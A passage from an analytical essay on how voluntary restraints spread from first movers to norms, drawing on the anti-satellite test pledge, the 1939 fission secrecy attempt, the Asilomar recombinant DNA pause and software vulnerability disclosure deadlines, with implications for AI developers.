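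Norms are hard to observe directly, but one sign of a norm is that people who break it often explain why. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the United States, which felt it had to justify its continued use of land mines in South Korea. It would have felt no such need without an emerging norm against the mines. By the same reasoning, a developer that skips a test and publishes a long explanation is stronger evidence of a norm than one that skips it and says nothing.

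### From a few adopters to many

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle for international norms. It begins with *norm entrepreneurs*, people who argue for a new standard of behaviour. Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker, for example, campaigned for the protection of medical staff and wounded soldiers after seeing the aftermath of the battle of Solferino in 1859. He helped found the organisation that became the Red Cross, and the first Geneva Convention followed. If entrepreneurs persuade enough states, the norm reaches a tipping point and then spreads quickly in a *cascade*. States now adopt it because they want legitimacy, conformity or a good reputation. In the last stage, *internalisation*, which many norms never reach, hardly anyone debates the norm any more.

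The spread of women's suffrage shows how much the stages can differ. Campaigners took from 1848 to 1930 to persuade twenty countries to give women the vote, and none of those countries did so without strong domestic pressure. Some forty-eight more followed in the next twenty years, some of them without such pressure. New Zealand, Australia and Finland were the earliest adopters, and the United States and Britain lagged by ten to twenty years, so a first mover evidently need not be the most powerful actor in its field.

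Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a norm rarely reaches its tipping point before a third of all states have adopted it. About a third had adopted women's suffrage in 1930, and a similar share, 60 states, supported the ban on land mines in May 1997. By their count, 124 states had accepted the land mine treaty by December. They call the threshold tentative and admit that nobody can predict when tipping will occur. They also call a state *critical* if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. A country that neither made nor used land mines was therefore not critical to the ban. Britain and France were critical because they produced land mines, and their support in mid-1997 may have helped start the cascade. The United States later refused to join, but the norm spread without it.

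*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) describes a controlled experiment to find a tipping point. The researchers recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, software paired the members of each group at random, showed both partners the same picture of a face and asked each to name it. The researchers paid players who chose the same name as their partner and penalised those who did not. Players saw only their own and their partner's choices, yet every group soon agreed on a name.

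The researchers then added people who were told to always use the same new name. In the five groups where this committed minority made up less than 25% of the population, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five where it made up 25% or more, most of the other players switched. Minorities of 25% to 27% won over 72% to 100% of the other players. In one pair of groups, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success.

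Centola and colleagues had predicted this threshold with a model similar to Young's, in which players choose the best reply to what they remember. The minority has to be larger when players have longer memories, though it stays well below half. The researchers warn that 25% is not a universal figure.

The percentage does not carry over to an industry with five leading companies, where one equal-sized company would be 20% and two would be 40%. The players were strangers with equal influence, while companies differ greatly in size and watch specific competitors. More importantly, either name for the face worked equally well if others used it, and the minority lost nothing by persisting. A developer that keeps waiting while others release may run out of money. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* comes closer to this situation, because its participants had to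 weigh the benefit of abandoning a norm against the pressure to conform. Their preferences changed gradually, and the experiment tested when a group would give up a norm that no longer suited it. The experiment by Centola and colleagues is most useful as evidence that scattered people who adopt a new norm tend to return to the old one. In the groups with small minorities, every player who had switched eventually went back to the old name.

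### When a practice becomes law

A practice becomes customary international law only if states follow it regularly and accept that the law obliges them to. States regularly roll out a red carpet for visiting heads of state, for example, but not because they believe the law requires it. In the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, the International Court of Justice said that a practice could become custom within a short time, but only if it was extensive and virtually uniform, including among the states whose interests it specially affected. The court also found that several states had drawn their sea boundaries by the same method, but that this did not establish a custom because they had not shown that they felt obliged to use it.

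Companies are more likely to encounter custom in negligence law, where a court asks whether someone took reasonable care and treats the usual practice of the trade as evidence. The best-known statement of the limits of such evidence comes from an American appeal over two coal barges that sank off New Jersey in March 1928. The tugs towing them had passed a safe harbour on the way to New York. Their crews did not know that the evening forecast predicted strong winds, because their radios did not work. *The T.J. Hooper* (1931), the trial decision from the Southern District of New York, records the cargo owners' argument that the tugs should have had working radios. Only one towing line routinely equipped its tugs with radios.

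In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) ruled against the tugs. He wrote that reasonable prudence was usually the same as common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts had the final say. He also found no general custom in this case, because some tugs had radios and others did not. Where some had thought a device necessary, a court could say that they were right and the others "too slack".

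American courts were still citing Hand's opinion in the 1990s. Under it, a careful company's practice can count against its competitors long before most of them adopt it. Following common practice does not by itself protect a company, even if everyone is copying a respected first mover. But Hand's reasoning depended on radios being cheap and reasonably reliable, and on his finding that masters who heard the forecast would have taken shelter. A claimant could use the opinion more easily against a developer that skipped an inexpensive test than against one that declined to wait several months.

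### The American pledge on anti-satellite tests

A recent case from space policy passed through several of these stages quickly, then met resistance from the countries that mattered most. On 18 April 2022, US Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly up from the Earth to hit a satellite. Such tests can leave debris that threatens other spacecraft. The White House's *Vice President Harris Advances National Security Norms in Space* (2022) states that the United States wanted to establish its commitment as a new international norm and called on other nations to make similar commitments. A statement the next day cited Russia's test of November 2021 and a Chinese test in 2007.

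The US pledge not to conduct destructive anti-satellite (ASAT) missile tests was easy for other countries to copy because it covered only one kind of test. A country that made the same pledge could still own the missiles or test them without destroying anything. The Center for Space Policy and Strategy's *US pledges no destructive ASAT missile tests, urges international norm* (2022) called it "novel if narrow". The pledge also competed with an existing proposal, since Russia and China had long promoted a treaty against placing weapons in space.

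The pledge was weaker as a signal. SpacePolicyOnline's *VP Harris Pledges No U.S. Destructive ASAT Tests* (2022) lists the United States, Russia, China and India as the four countries that had already hit one of their own satellites with a missile. The United States had little left to prove by another such test, and because it had so many satellites, it stood to gain if others stopped creating debris. In the break-even rule, C was low and B was high. This made the pledge sensible, but observers could learn little from it about how much the United States would sacrifice for the norm. A country still hoping to develop the weapon would give up more by joining the pledge.

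Canada joined in May 2022. New Zealand, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France followed by early December (Breaking Defense, *US call for halting kinetic anti-satellite tests gets boost from UN vote*, 2022). On 7 December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions and 20 members not voting, for an American-sponsored resolution that called on all states to make the commitment (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Russia and Syria voted against it (Via Satellite, 2022). SpaceNews reported that India abstained and quoted Harris as saying that the vote helped to establish the norm.

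By October 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, according to the Secure World Foundation's *Direct-Ascent Antisatellite Missile Tests*. The 155 votes came from 80% of the UN's members, far above the tipping point of a third, but the 37 pledges came from only 19%, since it is easier to vote for a commitment than to make one. Of the four countries that had demonstrated the weapon, only the United States had pledged. These four are the critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, because any one of them could fill an orbit with debris while everyone else kept the rule. Costa Rica, which joined in October 2023, could not have carried out such a test. Japan and France, which launch their own rockets, come closer to having that ability.

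The pledge had not become law either. *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban* (Foye and Rosa Hernández, 2022) noted, while the resolution was still in committee, that it is not legally binding. It did ask states to take further practical steps and to contribute to binding agreements. Such votes can be evidence that states accept a rule, but two of the specially affected states voted against the resolution and a third abstained, so it would be hard to argue that a custom had formed.

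### Telling influence from coincidence

Followers may do what a first mover did without being influenced by it. Four tests help show whether it influenced them: timing, whether they cite the first mover, whether they accept a disadvantage by adopting the practice, and whether the practice continues after the first mover stops.

Timing is the easiest evidence of influence to check and to misread. Canada made its pledge a month after the United States, which is consistent with following its example. But a UN working group on threats in space began its discussions that same month, and Russia's test had taken place only six months earlier, so both countries had other reasons to act at about the same time. Hand faced the same problem in *The T.J. Hooper*, where one tug took shelter on the afternoon before the storm and three others followed it in. Two of the followers' masters testified, and both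 had also received the morning forecast. Hand concluded that the first tug's example had partly determined their decision, since the forecast alone might well have left them undecided. Potters and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by comparing followers who could see what the leader did with followers who could not. Outside the laboratory, the closest equivalent is to look at followers with no other apparent reason to act, such as the countries that gave women the vote after 1930 without a campaign at home.

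The evidence of influence is stronger if followers say at the time that the first mover influenced them. But companies rarely like to credit a competitor, so their silence is weak evidence against influence. A follower may also cite a respected predecessor to justify something it had already decided to do. Copied details can be better evidence than acknowledgements. Many companies might independently decide to test a model before release, but if one announced a waiting period of 14 days and several others then chose exactly the same length, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Other countries' pledges against anti-satellite tests are fairly good evidence of copying, because they cover the same narrow category of tests that the United States had chosen.

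A follower shows that it has adopted a practice in earnest when it gives something up to do so. If India promised not to destroy satellites with missiles, it would give up tests it could otherwise carry out, whereas the same promise from Costa Rica would change nothing. Such a sacrifice does not establish the motive, since a follower may make it entirely for its own reasons. It is most informative about the first mover's influence when the follower changed an existing plan, such as a launch date or a scheduled test, after the first mover acted.

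The hardest test for a practice comes when the first mover abandons it. If everyone else stops too, they were probably waiting only as long as the first mover did, or copying it out of habit. If they continue and criticise the first mover for stopping, the practice has become a norm that no longer depends on it. The land mine ban passed a version of this test when the United States, after initially supporting the ban, refused to sign the treaty and other states went ahead. The anti-satellite pledge had not been tested this way by October 2023, because the United States was still keeping it. Other evidence is also needed to show that the first mover caused the norm, since a practice that would have arisen anyway will usually survive the first mover's departure.

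## Scientists who held back: nuclear fission and recombinant DNA

In 1939 a few physicists in the United States tried to persuade every capable laboratory outside the dictatorships to stop publishing on nuclear fission. A group in Paris declined, and the attempt collapsed within weeks. In 1974 a committee of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of gene-splicing experiment, and by most accounts everyone did. Neither group could punish a rival who went ahead. But the biologists' pause could survive one defector, and they gave people a way to resume work.

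### Szilard's request

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear chain reactions in 1933. In the kind that proved possible, a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split further nuclei. In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought the secrecy alien to science and the reaction unworkable, according to the historian Weart in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). The reactions Szilard then had in mind were in fact unworkable.

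News of uranium fission reached Leo Szilard in New York in January 1939. He suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who answered "Nuts!" Fermi doubted that fission would release enough neutrons for a chain reaction and thought the cautious course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that a chain reaction would happen.

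On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who ran a nuclear laboratory in Paris. In his reminiscences, published in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled telling Joliot that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons and a chain reaction might be possible. The letter, which survives in the correspondence between Joliot and Szilard, was much vaguer. In it, Szilard wrote that some physicists were discussing whether to keep such work out of the journals, that they had reached no conclusion, and that he would cable if they did. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was studying fission, but he did not ask for secrecy. The French heard nothing more for weeks and assumed that the Americans had dropped the idea.

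By mid-March both groups had found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, a day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, then pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi disliked the idea, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to delay publication.

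The French paper appeared in *Nature* almost at once. Fermi thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which largely determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. He also expected Joliot to give in if the Americans stayed silent, because Joliot would be sharing his results without seeing theirs. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, had to make the decision, and he took his time.

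On 31 March, without waiting for Szilard, his friend the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose specific terms. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first. The journals would delay printing until it was certain that no harm would follow, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers, and Szilard's circle brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*. Niels Bohr, who was visiting from Denmark, doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts but went along, which left the French as the main group yet to agree.

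### Why the French published

Joliot first replied that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had reported the Washington group's work on 24 February. The group had studied neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this by cable and asked again. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and his opinion was "to publish now".

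Accounts of Joliot's reasons for refusing differ. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of 1945, Smyth says that Joliot apparently refused because of a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent before all the Americans joined the agreement. Smyth may well be referring to the same Washington work. Joliot gave Szilard his own explanation on 19 April. He accepted the principle of an agreement, but said it would work only if it covered every laboratory able to take up the question. He added that scientific journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy fission could release, and that these were his only reasons.

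Joliot's colleagues later remembered several more reasons for his refusal, which Weart collected. The French group thought that bombs were many years away and that industrial nuclear power was much closer. To raise money for it, they needed to be first with discoveries. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle. The group also doubted that everybody would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. In Weart's view, a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. Joliot wrote his letter at the time, but he had an obvious reason to leave ambition and mistrust out of it, so the later recollections are probably closer to the whole truth.

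On 7 April the French sent *Nature* an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which appeared on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, so the paper made a chain reaction look easier than it was. It convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Pegram meanwhile decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group asked the *Physical Review* to print its papers.

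A single capable rival was enough to defeat the restraint, even if every other laboratory kept its promise. Weart knows of no groups besides Columbia and Paris that were doing this kind of experiment at the time. Once Joliot had published the number, the Americans protected nothing by withholding theirs and only lost credit. Szilard argued that Joliot would suffer for his isolation, but he left out what Joliot gained by publishing.

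The terms were also weak because nobody had the job of deciding when publication had become harmless, and further research seemed at least as likely to increase the danger as to remove it. A laboratory that joined was therefore agreeing to wait indefinitely, relying on promises from people it hardly knew.

### The restraint returns in 1940

Szilard persisted, telling Joliot in July 1939 that physicists might still be able to halt certain publications later and form "a sort of second line of defense". After war broke out in September, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, while those in the neutral United States continued much as before. A government committee on uranium offered no help. At its meeting in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

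Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. In April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. He had also noticed that secrecy hurts a young physicist more than a famous one, and suggested paying those who had not yet made a name for themselves.

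Fermi and Anderson then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could slow neutrons in a reactor without using them up. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this quiet, but this time Pegram took Szilard's side. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, gave up on carbon and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Nobody can test that, but the secrecy of 1940 clearly protected a result that competitors did not know, whereas the secrecy of 1939 had done so for only a few weeks.

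In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, published the first step towards making plutonium, apparently without seeing its connection with bombs. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then proposed a censorship committee for American journals, and his part of it dealt with uranium. Editors sent him papers on fission, he posted them to experts for review, and the committee cleared or withheld them. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any government official taking part.

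Breit offered authors much the same protection for their priority as Weisskopf had offered Joliot. But the French and British had by then stopped publishing, so an American who stayed silent was much less likely to lose credit for a discovery to scientists in Paris. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier but now accepted it because the country was practically at war. The scientists' example probably mattered less than the German advance through France.

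### Berg puts off his own experiment

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg and his laboratory at Stanford University were working on such a combination, using SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the virus's genes into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. That summer she described the plan while taking a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread a cancer-causing gene, and he urged Berg to stop.

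*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), a historian's account, reports that Berg at first saw no real danger. Mertz, who already had doubts about genetic engineering, told him that she would not continue. Berg suspended the work that winter and later assured Pollack that his laboratory would not put SV40 into *E. coli*. Berg's laboratory had the means to try, as one of his researchers had joined the virus to bacterial DNA in October 1971, and by June 1972 Mertz had a far easier way of making such hybrids. When someone at a meeting asked Mertz whether she had put her hybrids into bacteria, she said that she had sterilised the hybrids instead.

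Berg delayed for the sake of safety and set no terms for others to copy. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the corridor from Berg, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) realised that they could use Mertz's method on *plasmids*, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. They succeeded in March 1973. Later that year another of Berg's students, John Morrow, helped them copy frog DNA in bacteria without telling Berg beforehand. Cohen and Boyer became the legal inventors of gene cloning, and Berg's group lost the lead. Cohen and Boyer had not defied Berg, since their experiments left out the tumour virus that had alarmed Pollack. But Berg's restraint gave them a chance to get ahead, and it did not slow the field much.

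### The letter of July 1974

Boyer announced the first result at a conference in June 1973. The scientists there were worried enough to write to the US National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg to lead a committee. The committee's letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists throughout the world to join its members in deferring two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, such as bacterial plasmids. For experiments with other animal DNA, the letter asked only for careful thought.

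"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" admitted that the dangers were potential and that there were few data on them. It asked scientists to wait until the hazards had been better evaluated or there were adequate ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. It also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee to draft guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the following year.

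Berg reports that the pause was universally observed, as does the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Berg was describing his own achievement, and nobody was inspecting laboratories, so "universally" means that no breach became known. The claim is still plausible, because the pause lasted about seven months and left most of the field free to continue.

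Szilard was a marginal figure when he approached Joliot. The signatories of the biologists' letter included Cohen, Boyer, David Hogness and Ronald Davis, who had led or taken part in the experiments it cited as grounds for concern. Scientists deciding whether to join the pause could see that likely competitors had promised to stop too. The pause also required a sacrifice from Cohen, who worked on antibiotic resistance. But he had protected his own interests by submitting an invention disclosure to Stanford in June 1974, a month before the letter appeared. The university applied for a patent in November.

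What each group held back mattered at least as much. Physicists had to withhold knowledge, which one publication would give to everybody, while biologists had to put off making organisms that might escape. If a laboratory in another country had broken the biologists' pause, it would have created a risk, and it could have angered the others and perhaps started a rush. But every other laboratory would still have reduced the total risk by waiting.

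### How Asilomar ended the pause

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide whether to resume the paused experiments. Lawyers, officials and journalists also attended. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported that most of the work should go ahead with suitable safeguards. They recommended that scientists build containment into the design of every experiment and match its strength as closely as possible to the estimated risk. The statement defined four levels of containment.

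| Level of risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, entry for laboratory staff only, safety cabinets for work that creates fine sprays |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, bacteria with little ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
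| High | Work that could cause severe disease or ecological disruption | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria that cannot spread |

These levels set conditions for ending the pause. In July 1974, biologists had to wait for someone to establish that the work was safe, which might have taken decades. After Asilomar, they could look up the level for their type of experiment and begin once their laboratory met it, so different experiments could resume at different times. Berg's own SV40 experiment, which the letter had put off completely, now belonged in the moderate category, although it had to wait for suitably weakened bacteria.

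Participants realised that they could breed strains of the bacteria that were unable to survive outside the laboratory, and they agreed to share them freely. According to the statement, such strains were expected to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Scientists who wanted to get back to work therefore had a reason to improve safety, because doing so would shorten the delay, whereas a physicist in 1939 could do nothing to make a paper on neutrons less dangerous.

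Berg and colleagues acknowledged that early estimates of risk would be intuitive, and they called the levels they assigned interim, to be raised or lowered with experience. They continued to defer some experiments, including those with DNA from highly dangerous microbes, those with toxin genes, and cultures of more than ten litres that could make harmful products. They also recommended annual workshops to reassess the rules. Revisable rules were easier for a divided meeting to accept because sceptics could hope to see them loosened.

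### From guidelines to relaxation

On 23 June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines that replaced the Asilomar recommendations. The new guidelines were stricter, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. Talbot (1983), in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, explains that they assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment for the laboratory and a level of biological containment for the organisms.

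The guidelines were not law, but they took effect the same day for NIH laboratories, grantees and contractors, and NIH expected other laboratories to adopt them (NIH, 1976). An interagency committee then persuaded the other federal agencies involved to make the researchers they funded follow the guidelines. An agency could enforce compliance on anyone who received federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). A university biologist who ignored the rules could lose the grant that paid for the laboratory. Joliot had faced the opposite incentive, because he expected publication to bring in funds.

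Enforcement through funding did not cover private companies, and even researchers it did cover broke the rules. In January 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, began copying the rat insulin gene with a plasmid that he wrongly believed the NIH had cleared for use. Yi reports that the group learned of the mistake on 4 February, continued working with the material into March and eventually destroyed it. An observer in Boyer's laboratory, where young scientists were racing to clone the insulin gene, wrote that it seemed "almost chic" not to know the rules.

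The guidelines did not bind private research, but they still changed how Genentech, the company that Boyer co-founded in 1976, made insulin. Its competitors wanted to clone the natural human insulin gene, which required a laboratory with the strictest containment. The guidelines were mainly about unknown fragments of natural DNA, so Genentech paid chemists to build an artificial gene instead. The company produced insulin in bacteria in September 1978.

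The NIH began relaxing the guidelines late in 1978. Biologists had discovered that the genes of higher organisms contain stretches that bacteria cannot process, so a bacterium carrying a natural animal gene was less likely to make the animal's protein. Berg writes in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (2004) that scientists had since carried out hundreds of millions of experiments with no documented hazard to public health. He accepts the overwhelming view that those who had seen no risk were correct. The pause therefore improved safety less than its supporters expected. They could not have known that in 1974, and the relaxation followed the Asilomar plan of adjusting precautions to the evidence.

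### Criticisms of Asilomar

Critics objected that scientists had written their own rules. At a public hearing on the draft guidelines, Roy Curtiss, a prominent researcher in the field, warned that people might see a vested interest in the recommendations and asked the NIH to consult more widely. The organisers of Asilomar had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research, but did not invite him. At the opening session, David Baltimore ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses.

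Berg replies that those possibilities lay far in the future, while the experiments were about to happen and three days were barely enough to discuss the health risks. He adds that more than a tenth of the participants were journalists, who were free to report and criticise everything, and that the public trusted scientists who had raised the alarm against their own interests. The narrow agenda probably did help the meeting reach agreement. But press coverage did not give a vote to the public, who might be exposed to an escaped organism. Talbot describes an NIH advisory committee that included lay members, which partly met this complaint, but only after the basic approach was in place.

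Berg's defence is weakest on commerce. In 2004 he doubted that the Asilomar model would work for newer controversies, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them. Yi shows that it had already complicated the recombinant DNA controversy. Stanford had filed its patent application three months before the conference. Berg knew about the application and worried that publicity about it could derail the talks on safety, but most participants did not know. When colleagues later challenged Cohen about the patent, he argued that Stanford could use it to make industrial licensees follow the NIH guidelines.

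Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Governments were already dealing with biological weapons through this treaty, and a meeting of biologists could not have bound an army. The organisers could still have asked which of the new techniques would make weapons easier to build, since the biologists at the meeting were better placed to answer than most diplomats.

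The scientists also had a partly self-interested motive. *Trust in Science*, a paper on research bans, quotes Berg as saying that they feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on molecular biology. By acting first they kept more influence over the rules, and the United States passed no restrictive national law. This does not make the pause insincere, since the scientists held up work they wanted to do, but it helps explain why later scientists found the example attractive. When biologists proposed a ban on editing the inheritable DNA of human embryos, some of the 1970s organisers took part and cited Asilomar as the original discussion.

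Influenza researchers tried a pause of their own in January 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air, and critics feared an accident or misuse. Thirty-nine researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would stop such work for 60 days to allow time for discussion. They did not say what had to happen by then, and governments had not settled the rules when the 60 days ended, so the pause lasted until January 2013. Even then, the researchers said that work should resume only in countries that had decided on the conditions, which the United States had not yet done. In March 2012 the American government had told its agencies to review research they funded on certain dangerous microbes and toxins, and in February 2013 the health department added a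 special review before it would pay for such experiments with H5N1. Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, these rules worked mainly through public funding. The pause gave officials time to write them, but the dispute over whether to publish the two studies had started before the pause and might have led to the rules anyway.

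## Software flaws: how a waiting period became standard

People who look for security flaws in software use an arrangement called coordinated disclosure. The finder, who is the first mover, tells the software's maker about the flaw and then waits, usually for a fixed number of days, before publishing it. This is simpler than the arrangements of the physicists of 1939, who never agreed on when their silence should end, and the biologists of 1974, who needed an international meeting to settle the matter.

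The finder could instead publish at once. Users would learn of the danger, but so would attackers, and the maker would not have a *patch* (a correction to the program) ready. Or the finder could tell only the maker and let it decide when to publish. That protects users if nobody else finds the flaw, but it gives the maker little reason to hurry. Publishing later is a compromise with fairly little downside for the finder, which usually still gets the credit. The downside is greater for users, who keep using a faulty program without knowing it.

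Waiting suits software better than many other fields. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that a maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a flaw on their own, so secrecy protects less than it would for a difficult scientific discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume the same of their field, where OpenAI had borrowed the term "responsible disclosure" for the staged release of GPT-2.

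### Full disclosure and the 45-day compromise

In the 1990s many researchers practised *full disclosure*, which meant publishing the details of a flaw, often on the Bugtraq mailing list. They argued that software makers ignored private reports. Opponents answered that publication helped attackers. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which received reports of flaws and passed them on to makers, faced pressure from both sides.

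In October 2000 CERT/CC offered a compromise. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq's readers that the centre would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It might publish sooner if attackers were already using a flaw, or later if the fix required changing a technical standard, and it would negotiate other dates with software makers where necessary.

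Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, objected that attackers did not need 45 days, but conceded that CERT/CC could hardly satisfy both sides. Government Technology reported that Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq, attributed the change to younger staff who had grown up with full disclosure.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a waiting period of 45 days. The centre explains that researchers who see no responsible route to publication often feel they must publish on their own to pressure the maker. It also considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help.

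### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set up a team called Project Zero in 2014 to look for flaws in widely used software, including that of its competitors. For more than a decade before that, the team's researchers had let software makers choose when flaws were published. Project Zero (2019) reports that many patches took over six months in those years and that some flaws were never patched. The team therefore gave every maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and has revised the terms several times since.

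| Date | Project Zero's rule |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Publish after 90 days if there is no patch |
| February 2015 | Allow up to 14 more days if the maker commits to a patch within them |
| January 2020 | Wait the full 90 days even if a patch appears earlier |
| 2021 | If a patch appears in time, publish 30 days after it |
| July 2025 | Also announce within about a week that a flaw exists |
| November 2026 | Publish after 90 days, patch or no patch, with shorter periods to follow |

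The 14-day extension dealt with awkward timing, such as a maker whose monthly patches were due two days after the deadline. With the 2020 change, the team hoped for more thorough patches and wider installation, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*. But a maker that released a patch on day 85 left its users only five days to install it before the details came out. The 2021 version gave users 30 days to install a patch, which ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* describes as a cushion for businesses. Users who received a patch on day 20 also got 30 days, down from 70 under the 2020 rule.

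A patch can also be delayed before it reaches the company that has to deliver it. A phone maker, for instance, may have to wait for a chip supplier's repair and then build it into its own updates. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, called this the "upstream patch gap" and announced a trial to shorten it. Soon after reporting a flaw, the team would name the product, its maker and the deadline, but give no technical details, so that companies using the product knew to ask for a patch. Willis argued that this would not help attackers, because everybody expects complex software to contain flaws, but he accepted that it might bring some makers unwelcome attention. Project Zero generally refuses to privately warn companies that use a flawed product, because it has seen private sharing lead to leaks and slower patches.

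### Why other finders copied the deadline

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the 90-day period as the industry norm. Finders copied the idea of a fixed deadline more widely than the 90-day figure. The security company VulnCheck, for example, gives makers 120 days and no extensions in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. If attackers are already using the flaw, it allows only seven days, as Google and Anthropic do. The shared figure may reflect copying, although a week is also an obvious choice.

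When researchers waited for a fix without setting a deadline, they gave others little to copy and gave makers no date to work towards. Anyone who finds a flaw can state a deadline in an email, and can adopt the practice alone. Joliot, by contrast, would not hold back his fission results unless every capable laboratory did the same. A researcher who gives one maker 90 days loses very little if somebody else gives another maker 30.

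Deadlines also put pressure on researchers who don't set them. Project Zero acknowledges that some software makers handle its reports before reports without a deadline. Researchers who set no deadline may therefore wait longer, and can get their reports handled sooner by setting one, as Project Zero encourages others to do.

Makers had good reason to believe the threat. By July 2025 Project Zero had published 95 flaws for which users had no patch, and it had granted special extensions in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension covered Spectre and Meltdown, a group of processor flaws, which it published after 216 days. Project Zero also applied the deadline to its own employer, Google. On 3 November 2026 *Reporting Transparency*, its public log, listed six overdue, unpatched flaws, five of them in Google's Android and Pixel products. Competitors therefore cannot easily dismiss the rule as a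 way to harm them.

### How long should a finder wait?

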